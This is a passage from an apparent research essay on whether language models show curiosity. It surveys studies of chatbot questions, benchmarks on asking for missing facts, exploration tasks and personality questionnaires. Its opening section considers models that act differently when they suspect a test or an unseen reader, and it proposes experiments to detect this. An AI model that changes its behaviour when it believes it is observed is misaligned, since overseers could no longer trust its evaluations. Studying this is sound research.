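Suspicion restores the reader whom the experiment was meant to remove. In the worked example, a model with a habit of pleasing made a costly inquiry only 10% of the time, because nobody seemed to be there to please. Suppose that it suspects a test half the time, and that when it does, it inquires 80% of the time, as it would in a chat. Its overall rate is then

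$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

If we use 0.45 instead of 0.1, the same inquiry raises the probability of knowledge-seeking from 0.20 to only about 0.30, and pleasing remains the most likely explanation at 0.56. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make us underestimate its curiosity, because a curious model might stick closely to its task if it thought the test was about obedience.

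Researchers could tell the agent in some runs that a person will read its log, say nothing about this in others, and in a third group say that the software deletes the log each night. If the agent inquired steadily less as a reader became less likely, that would suggest it inquires to please the reader. If the rate stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent may not have believed the statement about deletion. A probe might help if researchers could use it to find a representation of being tested and show that the agent kept inquiring when that representation was absent.

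Ordinary work may offer better evidence than any laboratory experiment. When an agent spends a night reconciling a hospital's accounts, its user usually reads the final report and not the several hundred steps that led to it. With permission, a developer could review the records of those steps and count how often agents used extra time or searches to look up something they didn't need and never mentioned it.

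## Does the model ask good questions?

A model might ask excellent questions without caring about the answers, or want to know something and ask about it badly, like Watson's pupil, whose questions about refraction were too confused to get him anywhere. We can therefore examine how well models ask before we settle what motivates them, and there is far more evidence about their questions than about their motives. The evidence about questions comes from large collections of ordinary chats and from experiments in which researchers leave a fact out of a task and see whether the model asks for it.

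### What chatbots ask

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, sorted the questions that assistants asked in four public collections of conversations. They used these categories:

| Group | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-oriented | Information gap | "What problem does it solve?" |
| | Causal | "Why did this happen?" |
| | Broadening | "What else might explain this?" |
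| | Reflective | "What assumptions are you making?" |
| | Perspective-taking | "How might they interpret this?" |
| | Counterfactual | "What if the context changed?" |
| Other | Request for context | "What topic should this be about?" |
| | Clarification | "What do you mean by X?" |
| | Task management | "What format should I use?" |
| | Keeping the chat going | "Would you like me to continue?" |
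| Problematic | Prying | "Can you share personal details?" |
| | Leading | "Isn't this clearly best?" |

The hospital administrator's model asked about the missing Tuesdays after it had already returned its totals, so its question would probably count as an information-gap question and not as a request for context. Other cases are harder to classify. When a user complained that some code was wrong, a model asked for more information about why it wasn't working. Borah and colleagues class this as clarification, but a programmer might have asked the same question out of curiosity.

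Reflective questions raise a different difficulty, because the model may have nothing to learn from the answer. Watson would still count them as inquisitive, since an inquisitive person can aim to improve someone else's understanding. But a model that asked many of them might be a good teacher without being especially curious.

Three of the collections, WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, contain conversations between people and chatbots. In the fourth, OASST1, people wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies, so it shows how people behave when they take the assistant's role. Software first picked out anything in the assistant's messages that looked like a question. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then read each one in context, removed those that weren't addressed to the user (a line of dialogue in a story, for example) and classified the rest.

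| Collection | Questions put to the user | Curiosity-oriented | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |
| OASST1 | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |

Borah and colleagues put the share at 17–28% of all questions. Their figures are lower than those in the last column mainly because they also count the items that GPT-5 mini threw out. On either count, most of the questions did something other than inquire. These shares don't measure how often a model asks questions, so a model that rarely asks any could still score highly.

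Three people checked GPT-5 mini's classifications of 260 questions and agreed with it 92% of the time about whether a question was curiosity-oriented. The kappa was 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 20 questions that all three people saw, they agreed with one another 80% of the time. The sample is tiny, but this suggests that people also find some of these questions hard to classify.

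The models asked more curiosity-oriented questions where there was more to be curious about. In WildChat, 69.5% of their questions after a user's argument were curiosity-oriented, as were 60.7% of those after an academic or research request. The rate was lower when users fully specified a task. This is roughly the pattern we would want from a disposition to inquire, although Borah and colleagues identified the topics by keywords and describe the labels as coarse. The models most often asked information-gap, causal and broadening questions, and seldom asked anyone to reflect on their own reasoning or consider someone else's view.

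These results all come from old models. Among the models that the collections name, GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 54% once unclear and problematic questions are left out. Claude 2 was at 48%, and Llama 2 7B was at 20%. These rates are a poor way to rank even those old models, because each had different users who asked about different things. Borah and colleagues use "model curiosity" only for observable behaviour and make no claim about an inner state.

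### What users wrote next

Good questions should get people thinking. To test whether these did, Borah and colleagues matched each curiosity-oriented question with another kind of question from the same family of models and on the same broad topic. Among the possible matches, they chose the one whose earlier messages were most alike in length, number of questions and other such features. Then they compared the users' next messages. The first column of differences below comes from GPT-5 mini's judgement of up to 2,000 pairs per collection, and the other two come from a regression that adjusts for differences that remained after matching.

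| Collection | Next message shows curiosity | Length of next message | Next message contains any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | +12.1 points | +11.3 words | +2.0 points |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | +9.5 points | +5.9 words | −3.5 points |
| ShareGPT | +13.7 points | +3.3 words | −1.8 points |

Users wrote more, and more of what they wrote showed curiosity, but they didn't reliably ask more questions. The differences were small in OASST1, where curiosity was only 1.5 points higher and users didn't write more.

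These results don't show that the questions caused the difference. Someone already working through an argument gives a model more to ask about, and would probably have continued anyway. The matching removed only part of this problem. In WildChat, the replies containing curiosity-oriented questions were still about 0.8 standard deviations longer than the others, and the users had already written more. The regression can adjust for length but not for the user's interest, which wasn't recorded. The largest estimated differences in reasoning words also came from users who had used the most of them beforehand, so the questions may mostly have encouraged people who were already inclined to reason.

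There is also no good evidence that the effect lasts. In a separate sample of later messages, users who had received a curiosity-oriented question showed slightly less curiosity than the others for three turns, the same amount at the fourth and 1.4 points more at the fifth. Borah and colleagues think this might be a delayed effect. But all these differences were compatible with zero, so I wouldn't conclude anything from their order.

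### Do people want the question?

Borah and colleagues also asked 50 people in the United States to judge 230 items. Each item contained a user's message and three possible replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question. In one example, the user is thinking about changing careers but worries about regretting it. The direct answer lists things to compare, such as savings and skills. The ordinary question is whether the user would like a straightforward answer. The curiosity-oriented question is what would be hardest to give up in the present job and what a new career might make possible.

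Participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural, but they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking. Reflective and broadening questions did best, and causal questions did worst. People were most open to questions when the user wanted advice, creative help or help framing research, and less open when the user wanted an explanation.

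Borah and colleagues called a curiosity-oriented question useful if a participant said that it awakened curiosity, that the model should or could ask a follow-up, and that the question wasn't a burden. They required at least two participants, and at least two-thirds of those who judged the question, to agree. By this test, 18 questions were useful, 39 were not and 36 were unclear.

The choice in the example put the question at a disadvantage because the model that asked it gave no advice. Many people who prefer an answer over a question might like to have both, as when the administrator's model gave her the totals and then asked about the Tuesdays. The direct answer was also always the first option, which could have slightly favoured it.

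### Asking without a request

In most chats the user wants something done, but a plain remark leaves the model freer to choose between commenting and asking a question. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, tested a small model, Llama 3 8B, with 70 remarks such as "Maria refused to shake hands at the event". The prompt described the model as a "CURIOUS agent" but didn't tell it to ask questions.

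With that prompt alone, the model asked no questions. It was then trained on questions that people had posted online. A version with all its weights retrained asked questions in 20% of cases, and a version with an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed) did so in 75%. The fully retrained model often declared an interest instead of asking. It replied to a remark about football rituals in Brazil by saying that "as a curious agent" it would like to understand them better, then continued with statements, and a rater scoring tone might have called that reply curious.

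The 75% is hard to interpret because the researchers wrote every remark to invite a follow-up question. They didn't include remarks that needed no question, so the adapter may have taught the model to ask about everything, like the model that queries a cell in every table. They also removed the country's name from 30 remarks about culture, which left more to ask about. The adapter version then asked about 29 of them, up from 27, but that difference is too small to tell us much.

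Accuracy on one test rose from 48% to 56% when the adapter version asked questions about local customs and the original model answered them before choosing a response. Nobody supplied new facts, so the questions must have helped the model use what it had already learned in training.

### Asking for the missing fact

Chats have no answer key, so it is hard to say which question a model should have asked. Researchers can create an answer key by removing a fact from a problem. In an example from *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many she has now. The right question is how many she had at the start. The models tested chose from a list of possible questions, and exactly one missing fact would make each problem solvable.

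OpenAI's o1-preview picked a right question for 91% of school mathematics problems, but for only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of puzzles about stacking blocks. Difficulty with the logic doesn't fully explain the models' errors. When the researchers counted only puzzles that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, accuracy at choosing the question hardly changed on the logic puzzles. It usually rose on the block puzzles, but the best result was still only 54%. Watson would expect this, since working out what you are missing is a separate skill. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might do much better.

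A list of options also helps the model by signalling that there may be something to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 programming and database tasks with no such list. Each task had three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent couldn't resolve by itself. For example, an agent might have to count the "quick pit stops" in a database without being told how short a quick one is. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only when asked about it specifically and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". This comes close to applying Cabral's test of skill, because the colleague knew every missing fact.

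Trinh and colleagues measured two things. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap. They combined these into one score:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks fifty questions, four of which hit different gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, and its score is about 14.5%. An agent therefore can't do well by asking about everything, or by asking one safe question and guessing the rest. These were the results on database tasks, where each agent had three attempts:

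| Model | Recall | Precision | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 5.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 17.3% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 35.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 39.3% | 90.7% |

The two GPT models asked too few questions. Gemini found far more of the gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions didn't address one. Claude did best on these tasks, but on programming tasks its precision fell to 26.3% and its recall to 34.6%. No model solved even a tenth of the programming tasks. So these models could do the work and phrase a question, but were poor at judging when to ask.

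Asking good questions is hard partly because most gaps appear only once an agent starts exploring. When Claude had the task description but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Training can improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding it based on its questions, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the field it hadn't trained on.

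Their precision measure penalises questions that don't serve the task. An agent would lose marks for asking the colleague, purely out of curiosity about the records, why pit stops had become faster over the years. A high score therefore shows that an agent has Watson's skill of asking good questions, at least for its task, but doesn't show any particular motive for asking them.

The newest models have a mixed record. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on browser tasks such as booking a stay or sending a job offer. Another model played the users, who described each task in their own words and often left something out. On tasks that involved finding information, Astra asked a question in 23% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another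 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were not relevant to any requirement.

More questions wouldn't necessarily have helped. Requiring Astra to ask one did not recover all the points it lost when users phrased the tasks themselves. In most cases where agents lost points, they had acted on the user's request and got it wrong.

### Exploring without anyone to ask

A curious agent also has to find things out when nobody can answer its questions. In the game *Little Alchemy 2*, players combine elements to make new ones, without instructions. People do well by favouring elements likely to allow many further combinations, a property researchers call empowerment. Water, for instance, probably combines with more things than a bicycle does. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which a single language model explored about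 as well as a program that combined elements at random.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, looked inside models playing the same game and found information about uncertainty and the choice itself in earlier layers of the network, but information about empowerment only in later ones. They think the models settle on a move before considering what it might lead to. If so, the models could be exploring poorly because of the order in which they process information, rather than because they lack interest.

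Exploring badly is also different from making poor use of discoveries. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the reward an agent misses because it never found it from the reward it found but didn't use. By this measure, most models explored no better than a random baseline. The exceptions were Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one setting, Mistral Large had found about three-quarters of the reward it missed, so its final score alone would have made it look much less exploratory than it was.

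These experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025, so they don't measure how well current models explore. Gemini 2.5 Pro already explored much as people do in Molinaro and colleagues' potion game.

### Too little, too much and about right

Ross requires curiosity to be discerning, exacting and timely, which means a model can be too curious as well as not curious enough. Suppose a woman tells a model that her father has fallen asleep after lunch every day since March, and asks how to keep him awake. The model asks about March, and she replies that he started new blood pressure tablets then, but that it's probably just his age.

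| Requirement | Too little | Too much | About right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | Asks only whether she would like more tips | Asks whether her parents are happy together | Asks whether anything changed in March, such as a medicine |
| Exacting | Agrees that it's probably his age | Asks for the dose and date of every medicine he has taken in ten years | Asks whether he gets sleepy at about the same time after each tablet, and suggests checking with a pharmacist |
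| Timely | Mentions March only when she is saying goodbye | Asks eight questions before suggesting anything | Suggests a short walk after lunch and asks about March in the same reply |

Asking about her parents is prying. Family troubles can make people tired, but she has given the model no reason to raise them. Asking all eight questions is stalling, even if each one is sensible. Ross's academic who never finishes a project mostly harms her own work, but an assistant's untimely curiosity mostly wastes other people's time, which seems a good reason to hold the assistant to a stricter standard.

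Agents sometimes stall by asking for information they have already been given, as happened with over half of the questions in *PersonaCUABench*. They can also ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports how three models behaved on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Halfway is late if the request was plainly incomplete from the start, but it may be about right if the agent could discover the gap only by opening the files.

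### When silence is the right choice

A model that asks few questions may still be curious, because its role can discourage asking. A court interpreter may be fascinated by a witness's story, but she doesn't ask what happened next because her job is to translate. An assistant's role is less strict, but it still gives a model reasons not to ask, since the user came for help and usually has other things to do. The participants who preferred direct answers over being asked questions had much the same expectation.

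OASST1 allows a rough comparison with people in the assistant's role, because people wrote its assistant replies. Of the questions they asked, 28% were curiosity-oriented, almost exactly the same share as in ShareGPT, where a chatbot wrote the replies. Those people were presumably as curious as anyone else, but they may have held back because they thought an assistant should, or imitated the chatbots they knew. The two collections differ in other ways, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is still a reason not to treat a low share as a sign that the model lacks something.

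Instructions make an even bigger difference. In a small pilot, Borah and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 80 messages to which a curious question might have been a good reply. It asked a curiosity-oriented question in 1.2% of its replies when told to answer directly, 52.5% when told to ask if needed, and 83.8% when told to be curious. With the "if needed" instruction, it asked a question of some kind in 96% of its replies, which looks excessive given how few of the questions in the human study were clearly useful.

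The assistant's role doesn't justify every failure to ask, though. An interpreter who mishears a word has to ask the witness to repeat it, and the agents in Trinh and colleagues' tasks could not succeed without asking, so their silence was a failure of questioning. It may not have been a lack of interest, because Trinh and colleagues found that agents often held a confident but wrong belief and showed no sign of noticing a gap in their knowledge. On Loewenstein's theory, nobody can be curious about a gap they haven't noticed. But we also expect a curious person to notice gaps, so an agent that regularly missed them would have a weaker claim to curiosity.

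Silence about things the task doesn't need is harder to interpret, but a user can make it clearer by removing the need for tact. The administrator might say that she has an hour free and is happy to answer questions, but the model needn't ask any. If it then asked how one of her wards got a racehorse's name, its earlier silence was probably tact. Tact would be a poor explanation if the model asked only whether she would like a chart.

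## Is the disposition stable, and do self-reports count?

A trait has to hold across many situations, so one good question about a ward named after a racehorse doesn't show that a model has one. Psychologists often look for traits in people with questionnaires. Researchers have given such questionnaires to language models, most of which describe themselves as very curious. We need to know whether those answers match what the models do, and how consistent their behaviour would have to be to count as a trait.

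### A curiosity questionnaire for models

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground*, gave nine models the Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale Revised, which psychologists designed for people. It has 24 statements, such as "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn", and whoever takes it rates each one from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 7 ("completely describes me"). The statements form six groups of four:

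- Joyous exploration is enthusiasm for new knowledge and experiences.
- Deprivation sensitivity is frustration at an unsolved problem, which drives a person to solve it. (This is close to Loewenstein's idea of curiosity.)
- Stress tolerance is confidence in coping with the anxiety that new things can cause.
- Thrill seeking is willingness to take physical, financial or other risks for the sake of new experiences.
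- Overt social curiosity is a tendency to find out about other people by approaching them.
- Covert social curiosity is an interest in other people that needn't involve approaching them.

These were the average ratings for people, three of the models, and the lowest and highest of all nine:

| | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyous exploration | 5.03 | 6.58 | 7.00 | 6.08 | 5.03–7.00 |
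| Deprivation sensitivity | 4.54 | 6.20 | 5.94 | 4.90 | 4.75–6.23 |
| Stress tolerance | 5.36 | 4.40 | 3.92 | 3.45 | 3.45–4.40 |
| Thrill seeking | 4.93 | 4.71 | 4.38 | 1.58 | 1.58–4.71 |
| Overt social curiosity | 4.86 | 6.25 | 6.01 | 4.88 | 4.60–6.25 |
| Covert social curiosity | 4.16 | 5.00 | 5.53 | 2.90 | 2.90–5.53 |

Every model scored at least as high as people on joyous exploration and deprivation sensitivity, and below the human average on stress tolerance and thrill seeking. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have "a stronger thirst for knowledge than humans" but make conservative choices under uncertainty. The thrill-seeking result needs some caution, because a chart in the same paper contradicts the reported averages by showing GPT-4o and DeepSeek above people.

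An average can also hide a wide spread. DeepSeek's average of 3.92 for stress tolerance is near the middle of the 1 to 7 scale, but its standard deviation was 2.98, almost the largest the scale allows. It must have answered 1 or 7 nearly every time. Either it gave opposite answers to different statements, or its answers flipped when the researchers varied the wording, the language and the order of the scale.

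The researchers also checked whether the four statements in each group hang together, using a measure called McDonald's omega:

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \theta_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how closely the ratings of statement $i$ follow whatever the four statements have in common, and $\theta_i$ is the variation left over. If every $\lambda$ is 0.8, each $\theta$ is 0.36 and omega is 10.24 / 11.68, or about 0.88. If every $\lambda$ is 0.4, each $\theta$ is 0.84 and omega is about 0.43. Omega was between 0.80 and 0.90 for people and between 0.29 and 0.61 for Gemini.

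This comparison is not entirely fair. Omega is high for people largely because people differ from one another, so someone who agrees strongly with one statement about learning tends to agree with the next. Repeated runs of one model vary only with the prompt and chance, so even a model with a perfectly steady character could get a low omega. Gemini's ratings did vary widely, though, with standard deviations between 1.6 and 2.9.

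### What the same models did

Wang and colleagues don't regard questionnaire answers as entirely reliable, so they also adapted three experiments that psychologists had designed for people.

In a word game, models tried to complete nine-letter words with two or four letters missing, such as A--I-A-LE, for a bonus. They could then give up part of the bonus to see the correct answer. Each model played 60 words ten times each. Models chose to see the answer in 70–80% of cases, compared with 37.8% for people.

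This is the study's best evidence of a wish to know, because getting the answer came at the expense of the bonus and brought no further reward. But the bonus may have meant as little to the models as the coins did in Tagliabue and Dung's corridor. The wording of the choices is a bigger problem. A model could say that it needed the answer very much, needed it, didn't need it much because it might know it, or didn't need it because it knew it. A model that was unsure and didn't care had no suitable reply, so an honest one would probably have asked for the answer. Models also have good reason to be unsure in this game, because they work on tokens rather than letters, and because "admirable" and "available" both fit the example above.

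The game also offered the answer directly. Engländer and colleagues tested agents that came across solutions by themselves, and the agents mostly ignored them. These agents ran on different models from those in the game, so we can't compare the figures. Still, a model that accepts answers it is offered but ignores answers it finds may be agreeable rather than curious.

In another game, the model was in a submarine with two windows and chose which one to open. It might first learn that any of three kinds of fish could be outside window A and any of six outside window B. All the models chose the more uncertain window less often than people did. Llama came closest, with a gap of 15%, and InternLM hardly ever chose the more uncertain window.

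Wang and colleagues count this as thrill seeking, but nothing dangerous happens to anyone who opens window B. Psychologists originally used the game to study children's scientific curiosity. If the fish are equally likely, opening window B settles about 2.6 bits of uncertainty and opening window A about 1.6, so B is the better choice for someone who wants to learn as much as possible. We could therefore say that the two games measure much the same wish and give opposite results. (It also matters that the name of a fish isn't worth much to know.)

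Finally, each model chatted for ten rounds with a stranger played by another model, and the researchers counted the questions it asked the stranger about their life. GPT-4o and Gemini asked more than people did, while DeepSeek and Llama asked slightly fewer. To exclude pointless questioning, the researchers kept only conversations after which the model correctly guessed the stranger's personality type. This may also have excluded some conversations in which the model asked too few questions to guess correctly.

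Wang and colleagues say that the experiments agree with the questionnaire. That is roughly true of the models as a group, which reported a love of knowledge and a dislike of risk and then asked for answers and chose safe windows. It isn't true of some individual models:

| Model | Questionnaire | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.18 for thrill seeking | Chose uncertain windows more than any other model |
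| InternLM3 8B | 4.13 for thrill seeking | Hardly ever chose them |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.01 for overt social curiosity, against 4.86 for people | Asked the stranger slightly fewer questions than people did |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.90 for covert social curiosity, against 4.16 for people | Asked the stranger more questions than people did |

Llama and InternLM had almost the same self-reported scores for thrill seeking, but their behaviour differed more than that of any other two models. Gemini's case is weaker evidence of a mismatch between self-reports and behaviour, because someone who asks a lot of questions might have little interest in watching people from a distance.

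The researchers also trained small models to ask themselves questions such as "What if?" while solving problems. Qwen2.5 7B's score on a set of mathematical problems rose from 52.4 to 64.8, compared with 54.6 after training on ordinary step-by-step solutions. GPT-4o wrote the self-questioning examples, but learning from a stronger model probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 raised the score to only 54.2. So developers can train a useful habit of self-questioning. Nobody checked whether the trained model also asked more often about gaps in a hospital's admissions.

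### How to score high without being curious

A language model can answer a curiosity questionnaire consistently, as a curious person would, without having any tendency to look things up. It is trained on many diaries, interviews and job applications in which curious people describe themselves, and can learn from them that someone who loves solving puzzles probably also enjoys learning new things. Similarly, Conan Doyle could have scored near the top by answering as Sherlock Holmes, even when he was bored by the details that interested Holmes.

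Post-training can raise the score further by favouring a likeable speaker. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions rated themselves about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, the broad personality trait closest to curiosity. They also described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less when the researchers repeated the questions.

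If models answer by recognising what a questionnaire is about, disguising its purpose should make their answers less consistent. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tried this with eight open models and questionnaires about values and personality. They replaced the description "is talkative", for example, with one about keeping a conversation going after other people have run out of things to say. In the personality questionnaire, the trait that a statement measured accounted for 49% of the variation in a model's ratings with the original wording, but only 24% with the disguised wording. The effect was smaller for values, where the share fell from 53% to 43%.

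Post-training seems to strengthen this reliance on obvious wording, at least for values. In four pairs of models, it raised the share from 42% to 61% on average for the original statements, while the share for the disguised ones stayed at about 45%.

Song and colleagues also compared the models' questionnaire answers with what the models were likely to write to a user. They took 104 real requests, many of them for advice, with five possible replies to each. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, and those ratings showed the values and traits each reply expressed. The researchers then calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply.

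Two personality questionnaires ranked a model's traits in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only 0.26 for the longer questionnaire and 0.11 for the shorter one. People's own questionnaire scores did help to predict which replies they identified with, so the replies weren't simply a bad test. But a model might rarely write any of the five replies when it can answer freely, so the probabilities it gives them are only a partial guide to its behaviour.

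Neither study measured curiosity separately, but the statements in the curiosity scale have the same weakness. The one about seeing challenges as opportunities to learn, for example, is obviously meant to measure curiosity. A less obvious statement might describe someone who arrives late because he stopped to read a plaque.

### Do self-reports predict behaviour?

Han and colleagues tested whether self-reports match behaviour in 12 post-trained models. The models answered personality questionnaires, then did tasks that measured traits such as risk-taking, honesty about their own confidence, and willingness to give way when a user disagreed with them about a moral dilemma. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, which is about what we'd expect by chance.

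The researchers' instruction to be agreeable strongly affected how agreeable models said they were (a coefficient of 3.95), but it had almost no effect on how often they gave way to the user (0.03). A prompt saying "you are deeply curious" might likewise raise a model's score on a curiosity questionnaire more than it improves the questions the model asks.

The test may be too strict, though. Han and colleagues looked for some of these links among repeated runs of a single model. A questionnaire can predict people's behaviour because people differ, and those who call themselves adventurous tend to take more risks than those who don't. Repeated runs of one model have the same weights. If the model's character were perfectly steady, its self-reports wouldn't vary between runs, so they couldn't correlate with its behaviour.

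The largest models also did somewhat better. The links were in the same direction as in humans 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, although only Qwen's result was clearly above chance. All of these models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, so self-reports from the newest models may be more informative.

A self-report can also stay the same while the behaviour fades. *Stable Personas* (2026) describes long conversations with models prompted to adopt a persona. Models with a strong persona rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 as at turn 6. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of how strongly the models showed the persona fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described it. A model might likewise keep calling itself curious after it has stopped asking questions.

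Self-reports could still be useful if someone showed that they correlate with behaviour. A researcher could give a disguised questionnaire to many models, count how often each one follows up on an oddity, and see whether models with higher scores do so more often. Wang and colleagues had the materials for a small version of this comparison, but the results for individual models don't look promising.

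### When the wording or the order changes

If a questionnaire measures a lasting trait, rewording or repeating it shouldn't change the result much. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García and colleagues applied standard checks from psychology to 18 models. They gave each model two personality questionnaires and 11 related tests many times to see whether the scores were reliable and related to one another as they should.

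Later results vary a good deal. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that models' scores were much less stable than people's on a repeated test, and that they changed when the same statements were reworded. The order of the questions also matters for some models. According to *CAPE* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave much the same answers in any order, as people do, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B gave noticeably different answers, especially when all the questions about one trait came together.

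However, *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of this research, cites work in which GPT-3.5 and the small model Alpaca 7B were nearly as stable as humans. It also reports that among three versions of one model, the larger ones were more reliable. Instability may therefore be partly a weakness of small or early models.

The topic of a conversation can also affect the values a model expresses. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), models played fictional characters and real people, talked about various topics, and then answered a questionnaire about those characters' values. If one character cared more about tradition than another after a chat about one topic, that ranking should have stayed the same after a chat about a different topic. Every model's rankings were less stable than people's, though some models came much closer than others.

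Even a perfectly stable score would only show that a model always describes itself in the same way, which it could do without being curious.

### People vary too

Some philosophers doubt that people have stable traits either. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argued that psychology experiments give us little reason to believe in broad traits such as compassion. In one well-known experiment, most people who had just found a coin in a public telephone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, and almost nobody else did. If finding a coin makes that much difference, compassion doesn't seem to explain much about who helps. However, the experiment had only 41 participants, and attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. Doris allowed that people may have narrower traits, such as being honest about money at work. A model could similarly be inquisitive only about tables.

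In 2012 Mark Alfano extended this situationist challenge to intellectual virtues. He argued that these three claims can't all be true:

1. Many people know quite a lot.
2. Knowledge is true belief that a person gets and keeps through intellectual virtues of the kind responsibilists describe.
3. Most people's intellectual traits aren't virtues, because trivial things influence them too easily.

The evidence for the third claim includes experiments in which people were better at solving a puzzle that needs ingenuity after watching a short comedy film. A philosopher could give up the second claim and still admire curiosity, since we can value it without thinking that all knowledge depends on it. The third claim is more troubling here because, if it is true, few people are virtuously curious, and we can't reject a model just because its inquiries depend on things that shouldn't matter.

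The psychologist William Fleeson replied that a trait can be real even though behaviour varies a lot. He had people record how they were acting several times a day, and found that a typical person was sometimes talkative and sometimes quiet, but that their average talkativeness was very similar from one week to the next. He therefore described a trait as a distribution of behaviour with a stable average. Someone's behaviour on one occasion, such as asking no questions at a funeral or several when buying a used car, may not show how curious they usually are.

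This idea became part of Whole Trait Theory. According to *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), the theory attributes the variation to things such as a person's goals, beliefs and feelings. The variation is large. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes a study of Reddit users in which 72–74% of the variation in trait-related behaviour was within individuals rather than between them, although some of that was measurement noise.

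So a model that acts differently in different settings may only be doing what people do. For example, an agent told to be open-minded may show this differently in a casual chat than when working as a salesperson (*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, 2026), and we would expect the same of an open-minded person.

Fleeson's reply doesn't fully answer Doris and Alfano. A person's average behaviour could be stable just because trivial influences balance out over a week. If she helped strangers whenever she found a coin, and found one every third day, she would help at a steady rate. So besides her average, we need to know what her behaviour responds to.

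### Two models with the same average

*Personas Are Not People* offers a simple way to write this down:

$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

We can write behaviour as $Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\tau$ is a stable level, $s(X)$ is the response to the situation $X$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For curiosity, $Y$ could be what Borah and colleagues call the curiosity rate, the share of replies that contain at least one information-seeking question.

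Suppose we give two models four tasks, only two of which contain something worth asking about. We write a chatty version of each request ("Hi! Could you take a look at this for me?") and a terse one ("Do this."), and run each model on each version a hundred times. The rates below are invented.

| Task | Model A, chatty | Model A, terse | Model B, chatty | Model B, terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total a table with no Tuesdays | 82% | 78% | 76% | 8% |
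| Summarise a contract with an odd clause | 74% | 70% | 75% | 7% |
| Total a complete table | 8% | 4% | 73% | 5% |
| Put a list in alphabetical order | 4% | 0% | 72% | 4% |
| Average | 42% | 38% | 74% | 6% |

Both models ask a question in 40% of replies overall, so $\tau$ is 40 for each. The standard deviations of their rates are also similar, at 36 points for A and 34 for B. Someone who looked only at the average and the spread would think the models had much the same trait.

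The difference is in $s(X)$. We can work out how much of each model's variation comes from the task by averaging its two rates for each task, subtracting 40, squaring the results and taking their mean. For model A, the task averages are 80, 72, 6 and 2, which gives

$$\frac{40^2 + 32^2 + (-34)^2 + (-38)^2}{4} = 1306$$

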